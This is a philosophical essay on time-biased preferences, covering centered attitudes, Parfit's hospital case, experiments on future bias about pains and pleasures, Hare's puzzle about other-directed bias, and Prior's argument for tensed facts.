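# Bias toward the future and other preferences that depend on what time it is now

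## Preferences that depend on what time it is now

A woman has a dentist appointment on Thursday from three to four. She knows every dated fact about her week, including when the drilling starts, how much it hurts, and what she eats on Friday. At two o'clock she wishes the appointment were over, and at five she is glad that it is. Between two and five she learns nothing new about the week, and no dated fact about it changes. Philosophers call preferences like hers time biases, though most don't use "bias" to mean that anything is wrong with them. They disagree about whether a rational person can have such preferences.

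What she wants at two o'clock is hard to state on a standard account, where the object of a want is a proposition. A proposition amounts to a set of possible worlds, and a possible world is a complete way for history to go, from start to end. To want a proposition is to want the actual world to be in that set. But the world in which the drill runs from three to four on Thursday is the same world at two as it is at five. If her want were about which world is actual, then at two she would already have everything she has at five. She may also want a week with no dentist in it, but that is a different want, and it is unsatisfied at both times.

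### Wanting to be somewhere in time

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) proposed that the objects of belief and desire are properties, meaning sets of possible beings. Properties can replace propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds, because every proposition corresponds to the property of living in a world where it is true. Properties also allow distinctions that propositions don't, because some properties belong to only some of a world's inhabitants and so correspond to no set of worlds. An attitude is *de dicto* if its object is a proposition and *de se* if it consists in a person ascribing a property to himself.

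In Lewis's best-known case, two gods know every proposition that is true at their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis also applied the case to desire. Suppose both gods want to inhabit exactly the world they are in, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but there is no further proposition for him to want.

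To account for time, Lewis divided the person into momentary stages. An insomniac can know that he lies awake through the whole night of 13 to 14 February 1978, yet his stage at 3:49 can still wonder what time it is. In the example closest to the dentist case, Lewis expected to finish a round of graduate admissions on a Wednesday evening, sit down by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over", a phrase he took from the logician Arthur Prior. Earlier stages of Lewis have the same tastes and know the same facts about the world, but they are discontented because the chore is still ahead of them. The contented stage has a property they lack, that of being located after the end of admissions.

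The same idea has a second notation, which Lewis traced to W. V. Quine. Suppose a cat wants to be on a roof, away from a dog. In a world with many similar cats, some on roofs and some in the jaws of dogs, it is unclear whether the cat has what it wants until someone marks which cat it is. A centered world is a world with such a mark. For preferences about time, the mark has to pick out both a person and a time, so a centered world is a triple of a world, a person and a time. The dentist's patient compares two triples that differ only in time, and she prefers the later one.

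Decision theory ranks options by weighting the utility of each possibility by its probability. Lewis also asked what would change if those possibilities were centered worlds, and he answered "very little". Probabilities and utilities would attach to centered worlds, and the rest of the theory would stay the same. So a preference is not malformed merely because it is centered, and anyone who thinks the dentist's patient is irrational needs a different argument.

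In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry reached a related conclusion by considering how we explain actions. He describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and has believed all morning that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why he moves, since he had it all along. He gets up because he has just come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Replacing "now" with "at noon" or "when the bell rings" explains his action only if we assume he also believes that it is now noon or that the bell is now ringing. "Now" is in this sense an essential indexical, a word whose reference depends on when someone uses it and which no description can replace without losing the explanation.

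Perry's remedy, which differs from Lewis's, is to separate what a person believes from the state in which she believes it. All day the professor believes that the meeting begins at noon, but he passes through three states ("it will begin", "it is beginning", "it has begun"). The first calls for preparing, the second for going to the meeting, and the third for apologizing. Lewis thought this scheme would work as well as his own but found it needlessly complicated. The choice between them matters little for preferences about time.

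The professor's desire to be in the meeting room at noon on that day can be entirely dated. Only his belief has to refer to the present. Perry's cases therefore show that anyone who has to act at a particular time needs centered beliefs, but they leave open whether anyone needs centered preferences. A person could check the clock constantly and still not care, for its own sake, whether a pain is past or future.

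### The biases as weights on time

A preference about time is centered if its content refers to the holder's present ("that the pain be over by now") and uncentered, or dated, if it does not ("no pain on 3 May"). Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, makes the same distinction and gives an unusual example of a dated preference, a "bias toward the earlier" that Bradley Saad has defended. Someone with this bias would prefer a massacre to have happened recently rather than long ago, and good events to have happened in the distant past. The bias resembles impatience, but it depends on an event's position in history rather than its distance from now.

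A person is future-biased if, other things equal, she prefers her pains to be past and her pleasures to be future. She is absolutely future-biased if she gives past experiences no weight at all. She is near-biased if she prefers pleasures to come sooner and pains later. Present bias is extra concern for what is happening now compared with everything before and after it. Temporal neutrality, which opposes all these centered biases, is the view that the timing of an experience gives no reason, in itself, to care more or less about it. The debate mostly concerns a person's own pleasures and pains, partly because few people dispute that pleasure is good for her and pain is bad for her.

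Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, suggest treating near bias and future bias alike as ways of discounting utility along the dimension of time. A formula makes the suggestion exact. Let u(s) be how good or bad the experience at time s is in itself, positive for pleasure and negative for pain, and let t be the present. The value that a person sets on a whole course of experience is then

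V(t) = Σ w(s − t) × u(s), summed over all times s,

where w, the time weight, depends only on how far s lies from now. Future times have a positive distance, past times a negative one. The differences between the attitudes lie entirely in the shape of w. The table takes a stretch of life whose only event is a pain of −10 and gives its value from four vantage points, with weights chosen for illustration and distance d counted in days.

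| Attitude | Time weight w(d) | 30 days before | Day before | On the day | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 1 everywhere | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Future bias (absolute) | 1 for today and the future, 0 for the past | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Near bias, in both directions | falls by 2% with each day of distance | −5.5 | −9.8 | −10 | −9.8 |
| Near bias and future bias | falls by 2% a day ahead, 0 for the past | −5.5 | −9.8 | −10 | 0 |
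| Present bias | 1 today, 0.5 on every other day | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

Only the neutral row has a value that stays the same as the present moves. In the second row, the change from −10 to 0 represents the relief of the dentist's patient. Each bias applies to both pleasures and pains, and a single curve produces both preferences because the sign of u reverses the preference. If the weight falls with distance in time, she wants a pleasure soon and a pain late.

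Real people may have one curve for pains and another for pleasures, though. In surveys that *Bias Towards the Future* reviews, a majority preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future. If the events simply add up, these people give past pain less than a tenth of the weight of future pain. A majority also preferred ten past pleasures to one future pleasure, but in a follow-up study a majority preferred one future pleasure to two past ones, so past pleasure has between a tenth and a half of the weight of future pleasure. No single weight fits both sets of answers, so a description of typical respondents needs both curves.

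A dated preference does not fit the formula. Suppose someone minds pain on 3 May twice as much as pain on any other day. On 1 May, that date is two days ahead, so w(2) has to be 2. But on 2 May, the day two days ahead is 4 May, an ordinary day, so w(2) has to be 1. The double weight must stay on 3 May whatever the present date is, which requires V = Σ d(s) × u(s), where the weight d(s) depends only on the date s and not on the present, t.

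A person whose weights depend on when an outcome occurs relative to now can still rank dated outcomes the same way every day, as if her weights were on dates. This happens if w falls by the same proportion with each day, through all of the past and future. Then w(s − t) is the product of a factor that depends on t and a weight that depends on s, and the factor for t cancels when she compares two outcomes on any given day. But she then gives yesterday's pain more weight than today's, which is the reverse of future bias.

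### What belongs in the weight and what does not

A preference for the sooner of two pleasures need not come from w. Podgorski's example is a choice between dinner at a favourite restaurant tonight and a voucher for dinner there in a year. The restaurant may close, or the diner's tastes may change. If the voucher has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a dinner, and the pleasure of either dinner is 10, a temporally neutral person values tonight's dinner at 10 and the voucher at 7. Her choice of tonight's dinner could look like impatience to someone who didn't know her reasons. Uncertainty belongs in a probability that multiplies u(s), and a change of taste belongs in u(s) itself. Pure time preference is whatever remains in w after these corrections. Scheffler's *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes a passage in which John Rawls makes the same distinction. Rawls says that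 one may give a near advantage more weight because it is more certain, but not merely because it comes sooner.

People have reason to want money early because it earns interest, because they expect to be richer later and so to get less out of each extra pound, and because a promised payment may never arrive. Arif Ahmed observes that none of these reasons applies to well-being. Nobody can invest a pleasure for a future return, each unit of well-being is by definition worth as much as the last, and the later good in these cases is certain by stipulation.

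The wish for a life that improves is harder to classify. Someone who wants the good years to come last cares about order, so changing when her pleasures occur can satisfy or frustrate her. Podgorski compares her to a person who wants to have children only after marrying, since both want events to come in a certain order but neither gives weight to any date or distance from now in itself. The formula would need a separate term for the shape of the whole sequence to represent this wish. The wish also counteracts near bias, so a person who has both may look neutral in her choices.

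The philosopher of science Craig Callender thinks that no one actually has a pure time preference, which Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson define as a preference for a time "merely because of when it occurs". People age, they know that they will die, and the physical world runs down around them, so he thinks their preferences always have other grounds too. Greene replies, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, that the neutralist's argument does not require a preference based on nearness alone. Someone might take one cookie today over two tomorrow partly because tomorrow's may be stale and partly because today is sooner. That person has let nearness count, and one can ask whether it should. The reply seems right as far as it goes. The weight people give an event can depend on how near it is even when probabilities and tastes also vary, although that variation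 makes the effect of nearness difficult to measure.

### Three positions and their ancestry

Defenders of temporal neutrality hold that w should be flat over a whole life, past and future. On the hybrid view, a slope over the future is irrational, but a lower weight on the past is permissible or even obligatory. Permissivists about basic preferences hold that reason does not prescribe the shape of w, because it does not prescribe what anyone should care about. The hybrid view has long been the usual one. Greene and Sullivan (2015) reject it in favour of neutrality in *Against Time Bias*, but remark that almost no one finds future bias objectionable.

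Criticism of near bias begins with Plato. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that near and remote pleasures can differ only in how much pleasure and pain they contain, and compares the preference for the near to the way close objects look larger. His cure, as Sullivan (2014) recalls in *Featured Philosop-her*, is an "art of measurement". On this view, near bias is a mistake about the size of pleasures, and a person who measured correctly would no longer have it. This account leaves out someone who measures correctly and still prefers the lesser pleasure because it is sooner.

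In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", and permissivists still start from this claim. The same book contains an early attempt to explain why people feel differently about the past and the future.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, based the criticism on reasons rather than perception. He argued that the "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of consciousness than about another. Taken literally, this principle rules out both future bias and near bias. But his practical version of it, that one should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, covers only the present and future. *Bias Towards the Future* plausibly suggests that philosophers long ignored bias about the past because it seemed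 to have no practical effect. People trade near pleasures for distant ones every day, but nobody seems able to trade a future pleasure for a past one. Derek Parfit brought bias about the past into the debate in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with the example of a hospital patient who would rather have had a more painful operation yesterday than face a milder one today.

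## Past pain or future pain in Parfit's hospital case

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines that he is in hospital for an operation that is completely safe and always succeeds. The patient has to cooperate with the surgeon, so there is no anaesthetic, and Parfit remembers from an earlier operation how much it hurts. Because of the pain, the hospital now gives patients a drug afterwards that removes their memories of the last few hours. He wakes up, cannot remember going to sleep, and asks a nurse whether he has had his operation yet. She knows that he is one of two patients, but not which one. One had an operation yesterday that lasted ten hours, longer than any before it. The other will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check, Parfit hopes that he is the first patient. He would rather have suffered for ten hours than be about to suffer for one, and he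 thinks that most people in his place would feel the same.

### What the details are for

Most of the details remove some reason, other than timing, for hoping to be one patient or the other. Since the surgery always succeeds, Parfit has no medical consequences to fear either way. Since he has had it before, he can imagine the pain equally well whether it is past or future. The nurse can't remember which patient he is, so he can hope for one answer but has no choice to make. The operations differ in length so that preferring the past one means preferring more pain. If both took an hour, someone who hardly cared about timing might still prefer the past one because nothing else separated them, but so weak a preference would not outweigh nine extra hours of pain.

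The amnesia removes a difference between the two cases. Without the drug, a patient who suffered yesterday would have memories of the pain, which can themselves hurt, while a patient who expects pain today would not. With it, each patient can only believe that he did or will suffer and imagine how bad the pain is. But some writers hold that a person can rationally ignore a stretch of his life that no memory connects to the rest. If they are right, perhaps the ten hours don't count because the patient has forgotten them, rather than because they are past. Parfit replies that this view, even if correct, covers only a double amnesia, in which the sufferer has no memories during the pain and keeps none of it afterwards. The patient in his case has all his memories during the surgery. Besides, a man who knows that he is about to die has reason to care whether the death will be painful, although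 he will never remember it.

Parfit adds a second case without the drug, for anyone who still distrusts it. He wakes up remembering that he was in pain for a long time yesterday, but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the operation is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more hour to come today. Again he hopes for the first, which involves more pain in total but none still to come.

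Parfit aimed these cases at defenders of what he calls the Self-interest Theory, who say that a person should care equally about all parts of his future because mere timing has no rational significance. But whether a pain is past or future is also mere timing. If defenders find the patient's hope reasonable, they can no longer use this argument against near bias. To keep the argument, they would have to call it irrational to feel relieved that a pain is over, which Parfit expected most people to find hard to believe.

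### The arithmetic, and how the preference reverses

Suppose that an hour of pain counts as −1 if it is present or future and as −a if it is past. Yesterday's ten-hour operation then has a value of −10a, and today's one-hour operation has a value of −1. The patient prefers yesterday's operation when a is below 0.1. A temporally neutral patient has a = 1 and prefers today's operation because it involves nine fewer hours of pain.

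In the case without the drug, a weaker bias is enough to produce Parfit's preference. Five past hours of pain have a value of −5a, and two past hours with one to come have a value of −2a − 1, so the patient prefers the five past hours when a is less than 1/3. Someone whose weight on past pain is 0.2 agrees with Parfit here (−1 against −1.4) but disagrees with him about the ten-hour operation (−2 against −1). A person can therefore consistently share Parfit's reaction to one case and not the other.

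Parfit considers his patient at a single moment, while Tom Dougherty's version follows a patient through several days. She will have either four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday or two hours on Thursday, and she doesn't know which.

| Surgery | Value on Monday | Value on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours on Tuesday | −4 | −4a |
| Two hours on Thursday | −2 | −2 |

On Monday both possible operations are in the future, and she hopes for the shorter one on Thursday. Suppose that on Wednesday, when Tuesday's operation would be in the past, she has no memory of Tuesday and still doesn't know which schedule she is on. If a is below one half, she now hopes that she had the four hours on Tuesday. With a = 0.1, Tuesday's operation has a value of −0.4 and Thursday's has a value of −2, so she clearly prefers Tuesday's.

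This is dynamic inconsistency, which means ranking the same dated outcomes differently at different times with no new information. Noticing that it is Wednesday doesn't count as new information, because she knew on Monday that Wednesday would come. A defender of future bias can answer that she wanted the same thing on both days, as little pain as possible still ahead of her. Her centered preference and her time weights are indeed the same on both days, but her ranking of the dated surgeries has reversed. The reversal alone doesn't cause her more pain, because on Wednesday she can no longer arrange to have had surgery on Tuesday. It leads to more pain only if something is added to the case, such as the pills in Dougherty's story.

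### Does past pain count for nothing?

Parfit's case requires only that a is small, but in absolute future bias a is zero. An absolutely future-biased patient would accept any amount of past agony to avoid a pinprick this afternoon. She would also have no preference between ten hours of pain yesterday and one hour, if the rest of her life would go the same way.

Parfit's reports about himself come close to this. He imagines learning that he had four weeks of very painful treatment ten years ago, of which he has only a faint memory. Then he imagines waking on 1 June, believing it is 1 May, and learning that he has just been through a month of such treatment. He says he would regret the wasted month but not the agony. Recalling the worst pain he can remember, which lasted three days in 1979, doesn't distress him either. He believes most people are like him, though he knows a few who find the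 thought of their past suffering mildly distressing even without painful memories.

Chris Heathwood, who defends future bias as rational, has described the preference for past pain as a brute fact about human psychology. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite him for the view that the bias is absolute or nearly absolute. Sullivan also thinks people assign no value to merely past pains and pleasures, but she considers this a defect.

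Parfit's reports are weak evidence that past pain has a weight of zero. He describes what distresses him, but a person can be unmoved by a past pain and still prefer that there had been less of it. Introspection about one's feelings is also a poor way to tell a weight of 0.05 from zero, whereas experiments can at least vary the amount of pain.

### What people prefer for themselves

For years philosophers had one experiment to rely on, by the psychologists Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008). *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues 2021) reports that participants named fair pay for a session of boring data entry, either in the past or in the future. They awarded themselves 60 per cent more for the future session. If pay measures how bad the work is, past work has a weight of 1/1.6, or about 0.63, which is much too high to produce Parfit's preference. But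 fair pay is an indirect measure, because someone can be very glad that tedious work is over and still think it earned nearly the same wage.

Later researchers asked people directly what they preferred. In *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021), Miller and Latham, with Preston Greene and James Norton, asked participants to imagine being an astronaut on a long voyage with a machine that dispenses bland meals. Just once, the machine dispenses the astronaut's favourite meal or, in another version, the meal he most dislikes. For a moment the astronaut can't remember whether this happened yesterday or will happen tomorrow. Most participants preferred to learn that the disliked meal was past and the favourite meal still to come. Because participants compared one past meal with one future meal, the results show the direction of the bias but little about its size.

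To measure the size of the bias, Greene and colleagues changed the amounts to ten against one. The astronaut is now five years into a ten-year voyage. Either he had the disliked meal yesterday and nine times before that, or he will have it tomorrow and at no other time. Participants rated their agreement with a statement of preference on a seven-point scale, and half of them saw the opposite statement, to cancel out any general tendency to agree. The researchers recruited 522 US residents online and kept 302, excluding those who left questions unanswered or failed attention checks. Of the 88 people who considered their own disliked meals, 62.5 per cent preferred the ten past meals, 18.2 per cent preferred the single future one, and the others chose the midpoint. Most of this group therefore had the preference Parfit described, at the same ratio he used. However, the study excluded more than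 two-fifths of its sample, and ten bad meals over five years are very different from ten hours of surgery.

Of the 70 people who considered their own favourite meals, only 12.9 per cent preferred one future meal to ten past ones. In *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2022) nonetheless call the bias about pleasures robust, because people still preferred the future pleasure when the past pleasures outweighed it. Both findings can hold if people keep the preference at smaller ratios and give it up somewhere before ten to one. An absolutely future-biased person would prefer one future meal to any number of past ones, so most of these participants were not absolutely future-biased.

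Other experimenters have found Parfit's preference less consistently, even for pain. Shardlow and colleagues review a 2020 study in which Lee and several of the same researchers asked adults which of two characters they would rather be. For example, one had recently had a painful injection and the other was about to have one. Adults preferred to be the character whose pain was past when the amounts of pain were equal, but they typically gave up this preference as soon as the past character had suffered more. Latham, Miller and two colleagues asked about electric shocks and also found less future bias when the past pain was greater.

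Parfit's patient, unlike the characters in the 2020 study, is given a drug that erases the memory of the operation. Lee's group therefore ran another study, published in 2022, in which participants said whether they hoped for ten painful events in the past or one in the future. When the protagonist would never recover his memories, a majority hoped for the ten past events. When the memories were about to return, there was no clear preference. Parfit meant the drug to remove a complication, and it evidently does, but it also makes his example unusual, because people normally remember a long ordeal and the memory is one of the things they hope to avoid.

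But memory can't be the whole explanation of the conflict. The astronaut who preferred to have had ten disliked meals in the past had no lasting amnesia either, only a moment's confusion on waking. Perhaps, unlike the memory of pain, the memory of an unpleasant dinner is too slight to matter.

A smaller change of method had a larger effect. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) describes a follow-up in which Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton kept the original astronaut story, with one meal on either side, but replaced the agreement scale with a slider. The slider ran from a strong preference that the meal was yesterday to a strong preference that it will be tomorrow. They expected the same answers as before and got them for favourite meals, but most people now preferred the disliked meal to be tomorrow. The researchers suspect that the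 slider made participants feel as if they were choosing when the meal happened and might be able to make a future one less unpleasant. Whatever the cause, the bias about bad experiences changed direction with the response scale, so the evidence for it is less secure than the ten-to-one result alone suggests.

### Pain that one will remember

All these comparisons are between a past experience and a future one, so they don't separate how much people mind the past pain from how much they mind remembering it. Shardlow and colleagues separated the two by putting both options in the same tense. Participants imagined having a brain disease that comes in two forms. One form requires an hour of intensely painful radiation, which the patient forgets at first but remembers after a night's sleep. The other requires ten hours of intense pain, which the patient never remembers. Both treatments always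 work and carry the same risk.

Let m be how bad it is to live with the memory of the one hour. If the treatment is past, the remembered hour has a value of −a − m and the ten forgotten hours a value of −10a, so a person prefers the ten hours when m is greater than 9a. If the treatment is still to come, she prefers the ten hours only when m is greater than 9, which means that the memory of one hour of pain must be worse than nine hours of pain. An absolutely future-biased person, for whom a is zero, would prefer the ten past hours even if the memory was only slightly unpleasant.

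In the first experiment, 325 adults read either that the treatment was over or that it was still ahead. Some said what they hoped to hear from the nurse, and others said which of two patients they would rather be.

| Question | Treatment ahead: prefer ten forgotten hours | Treatment over: prefer ten forgotten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Which news do you hope for? | 14% | 41% |
| Which patient would you rather be? | 10% | 27% |

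People mind the extra nine hours of pain less once they are over, as future bias predicts. The effect is clear, but some of it may come from dread, because waiting for ten hours of pain is worse than waiting for one, and the experiment could not separate the pain from the waiting. The single hour was still the more common choice when the pain was past, though not by a significant margin among those who were hoping for news. If the people who chose it thought the memory would be unpleasant, past pain itself must have had some weight for them.

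Parfit thought that people who prefer the longer past pain would undoubtedly bring it about if they could. But asking people to choose seems, if anything, to make them less willing to accept that pain, though the difference between the rows was not statistically significant.

A second experiment gave 89 adults only the past version of the story and let them say they had no preference. Forty-two preferred one remembered hour of pain, 29 preferred ten forgotten hours and 18 were indifferent. The researchers then increased the pain in the option each person had chosen. Of the 29, about 60 per cent had switched by the time the forgotten pain reached 25 hours. About a quarter said they would never switch, even at 100 hours. These people, around 8 per cent of the whole sample, are the best candidates for absolute future bias.

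Even that may be too many. When the 29 chose among reasons for their answer, only seven picked the one closest to Parfit's, that the pain was "over and done with". Ten picked the reason that a pain they can't remember in some sense didn't happen to them. Those ten discounted the pain less because it was past than because they had forgotten it, which is the kind of explanation Parfit wanted to exclude. About a quarter of the 42 who gave the other answer would not have switched even if the remembered pain had lasted as long as the forgotten pain, which suggests that they valued having the memory, however painful. Five of the 42 cited possible long-term effects of ten hours of pain, although the story ruled out a difference in risk. Samples this small can't give reliable proportions, but people who agree about a case like Parfit's evidently do so for quite different reasons.

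### Other people's pain

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, noticed that he was indifferent only to his own past pain. He imagines being an exile who has left his widowed mother behind. He cares deeply about her but seldom gets news. Learning that she had suffered terribly in the year before she died would trouble him greatly, even though her suffering would be over, whereas learning that he himself had suffered terribly last year would trouble him little.

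Two cases in Caspar Hare's "A Puzzle about Other-Directed Time-Bias" (2008) suggest that the exile matters to the example. Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* (2021) retells them. Your daughter is spending the summer at a monastery in Japan and needs her wisdom teeth out. Depending on which drugs are available, she will have either a painful extraction on 27 July or an unpleasant but painless one on 29 July. In one case, you are far away and learn this from a letter that reaches you on the 28th. In the other, the letter comes earlier, you fly out, and on the 28th you are standing by her bed while she sleeps restlessly. In an informal poll by Hare, a large majority wanted her to have the painless operation on the 29th when they imagined being far away, but the painful one on the 27th when they imagined being at her bedside.

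So people seem to have the bias on behalf of someone they love when she is in front of them, and to lose it when she is far away. Hare (2013), in *Time*, suggests several causes. A nearby parent is vividly aware of the daughter's present condition and will talk to her soon, while she still wishes that she had already had the worse operation. A distant parent will talk to her only much later, when both will wish that she had had the milder one.

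Hare then argues that nobody can rationally have both preferences. Suppose the daughter is at one of two monasteries, and the parents don't know which. The father flies to one and the mother to the other. He is better at calming someone before an operation, and she is better at comforting someone afterwards. He arrives early on Thursday and finds someone asleep, but the light is too dim for him to tell whether it is his daughter. There are four possibilities.

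| | Daughter is here with him | Daughter is far away with her mother |
|---|---|---|
| Worse operation, yesterday | A | B |
| Milder operation, today | C | D |

If she has already had the operation, he would rather she were with her mother, who will comfort her better, so he prefers B to A. If the operation is still to come, he would rather she were with him, so he prefers C to D. In both comparisons, the preferred option gives her a better future and a past that is no worse, so neither a neutral nor a future-biased parent could object. But if he is future-biased about a daughter who is near, he prefers A to C, and if he is neutral about a daughter who is far away, he prefers D to B. He then prefers B to A, A to C, C to D and D to B, so whichever possibility he considers, he prefers another.

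If, as is usually assumed, rational preferences don't run in a circle, he has to stop treating the near and the far daughter differently, but the argument doesn't settle how. A neutralist can say he should prefer the milder operation wherever his daughter is. On his academic home page, *Caspar Hare*, Hare summarizes his 2008 paper as holding instead that one should want other people's pains to be behind them, just as one wants one's own to be. One of his reasons is that the neutral preference about the distant daughter becomes less stable as a parent learns more about her present condition, for instance from a video feed, and that one should suspect a preference that more information would remove. This reason isn't decisive, because a video feed stirs emotion as well as supplying information. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung agrees with Hare and argues that people ought to be time-biased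 about others' interests in the ways they are about their own.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the bias extends to other people's experiences. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson also asked participants what would be fair pay for someone else's data entry, and the timing of the work made no difference. Philosophers took this as confirmation that the bias concerns only one's own experiences. But when Miller and Latham and their co-authors told the astronaut story about another person, most participants still wanted his disliked meal to be past and his favourite meal to be future, though the bias was weaker than it was for themselves. When the choice was between ten past meals and one future meal, that difference disappeared. In Greene and colleagues' version, 77.1 per cent of the 70 people asked about the astronaut's disliked meals preferred ten in his past to one in his future.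 Of the 74 people asked about his favourite meals, only 16.2 per cent preferred the one future meal.

This surprised at least one of the researchers. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan had described a friend on the other side of the world who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have about an hour tomorrow, and they found it easy to imagine hoping that he had escaped the ten hours. The later explanation of the conflict is that Caruso's participants knew nothing about the stranger whose pay they were setting, whereas readers learn about Freddie's job, his likes and dislikes, and a morning when he wakes from a dream. According to this simulation hypothesis, readers who know enough about a person imagine being him and report what they would want in his place. The hypothesis fits Hare's point about vividness better than his point about distance, since Freddie is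 far away, somewhere between two planets. It also makes the answers about Freddie harder to interpret. If readers were imagining themselves on the ship, they were expressing a bias about their own experiences again, rather than a considered view that another person's past suffering matters less.

### Why the scope of the bias was thought to matter

It would have helped the neutralists if people were future-biased only about their own experiences, and David Brink, Dougherty, and Greene and Sullivan all used this idea to argue against future bias. If a pain's being past were itself a reason to mind it less, it should be a reason no matter who has the pain, just as a pain's mildness is. But people seemed to discount past pains when the pains were their own, where dread and relief are strongest, and not when they belonged to distant friends, whom people can consider with some detachment. The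 discount therefore seemed to come from emotion rather than from recognizing a reason.

The argument also concerned events that nobody feels. Parfit exempts events that bring pride or shame from the bias. Hare imagines knowing that his wife will be unfaithful to him once this week, and he thinks he would not care at all whether it has already happened. He would care about the timing of an awkward meeting with a colleague, because he has to sit through it. If so, the bias applies to experiences and not to harms in general. Here too the experiments only partly match the philosophers' expectations. For good events that the person doesn't feel, the average answer was neutral, but Miller and Latham and their co-authors did not find neutrality in every case. They concluded that it makes some difference whether an event is good or bad, whether it is felt, and whose it is, but that none of these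 alone determines people's preferences.

The argument was open to a reply even with its original premise. Most people care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, and few philosophers call that irrational just because it doesn't extend to everyone. A defender of future bias could say that the hospital patient is relieved because he doesn't have to go through the pain himself, and that a friend can share this relief only by sympathy. The premise now looks doubtful too, and Greene and colleagues accept that this argument for neutrality fails.

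They suggest a replacement based on the difference between pains and pleasures. If people discounted past experiences simply because they are past, the discount should be the same for both, and at ten to one it plainly isn't. The difference can't be explained by pains mattering more than pleasures. When someone compares ten past meals with one future meal of the same kind, the goodness or badness of a meal multiplies both sides and cancels out, leaving only the time weight. Memory might account for some of the difference, if people savour past treats more than they wince at past disappointments, but then the comparison doesn't isolate timing. The result also depends on the response scale. The bias was stronger for bad experiences when people agreed or disagreed with a statement. When they used the slider instead, the bias about favourite meals remained and the bias about disliked ones reversed.

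## Relief that pain is over, and what could justify it

Parfit's patient is relieved when the nurse tells him that his operation was yesterday. Surveys can show how many people would share his relief, but not what it is about or whether it makes sense. Arthur Prior asked what such relief is about in "Thank Goodness That's Over" (1959), twenty-five years before Parfit published the hospital case. He concluded that events are objectively past, present or future. If he was right, relief may simply be the proper response when a pain becomes past.

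### Prior's argument and the centered reply

Take the dentist's patient again. The drilling stops at four on Thursday, and a minute later she says "Thank goodness that's over". Applied to her, Prior's argument goes like this:

1. She is glad about something, and her words express what it is.
2. She is not glad that the drilling ends at four on Thursday. She knew that on Monday, when she felt no relief, and she would be just as relieved now if she had lost track of the date.
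3. Nor is she glad that the drilling ends just before she speaks. The two events stand in that order whatever the time is, and Prior asks why anyone should thank goodness for such a thing.
4. If dates and the order of events are the only facts about time, nothing is left for her to be glad about.
5. So there are further facts about time, such as the fact that the drilling is past, and they change as time passes.

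Latham, Miller and colleagues describe this in *Future bias in action* (2020) as a move from language to metaphysics. Relief requires tensed words that no tenseless paraphrase can replace, and those words require tensed facts, or at least a speaker who believes in them.

D. H. Mellor and Murray MacBeath gave the best-known replies to Prior's argument in the early 1980s, and MacBeath's is the simpler. To be relieved, the patient has to believe that the drilling is past, but a belief that only tensed words can express doesn't need a tensed fact to make it true. Her belief is true because she holds it after the drilling has ended. Lewis's account of centered attitudes gives the same result, since on that account she is glad to be located at a time after the drilling.

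A parallel case makes the reply more convincing. Two men are in a waiting room, and a nurse announces that only Mr Smith needs an operation. Mr Jones thinks "Thank goodness it's not me". He is not merely glad that Smith rather than Jones needs it, because if he had forgotten his own name, he would know that and feel no relief. Yet hardly anyone infers that there is a further fact about which man is really *me*. If his relief needs no such fact, it is hard to see why hers needs a fact about which time is really *now*.

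But this explains only what her relief is, not what justifies it. Jones has an obvious reason to be relieved, because he escapes the pain altogether, whereas the dentist's patient has an hour of drilling in her life whether it is Monday or Friday. A follower of Prior can therefore make a weaker claim, that her relief is appropriate only if the past really differs from the future. Olley Pearson defended Prior's conclusion against Mellor and MacBeath in a 2018 article about appropriate emotions.

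### Theories of time

On the dynamic view of time, or A-theory, events really are future, then present, then past, and time passes as they change in this way. On the static view, or B-theory, events only come before or after one another. Calling an event past then means that it is earlier than the remark itself, much as calling a tree "on the left" gives its position relative to the speaker. Podgorski observes that if that is all there is to being past, caring less about past events looks like caring less about events on one's left.

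The dynamic view removes this comparison but does not supply a reason for the bias. A defender still has to say what future pains have that past pains lack, and Podgorski finds that the main versions of the view give little help. According to presentists, only the present exists, so for the patient in Parfit's hospital, yesterday's operation and this afternoon's are equally unreal. On the moving spotlight theory, all times exist and the present moves along them like a spotlight. Yesterday and this afternoon are again on a par, since both are outside the light. On the growing block theory, the past and present exist, and reality grows as new events are added. Yesterday's pain is then real and this afternoon's is not, so if reality matters, the patient should hope that his operation is still to come.

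Future bias needs future pains to be real and past pains not to be, and only the shrinking block theory, on which the present and future exist but the past no longer does, provides that difference. Almost nobody believes the theory, though Casati and Torrengo argued in 2011 that it is at least no worse than the growing block. It also has a problem. Some defenders of the growing block explain what is special about the present by saying that the past is real but "dead", meaning that nobody in it is conscious. A believer in the shrinking block has similar grounds for saying that the future is dead. Future pains would then exist without anyone feeling them, and their existence alone doesn't seem to make them any worse.

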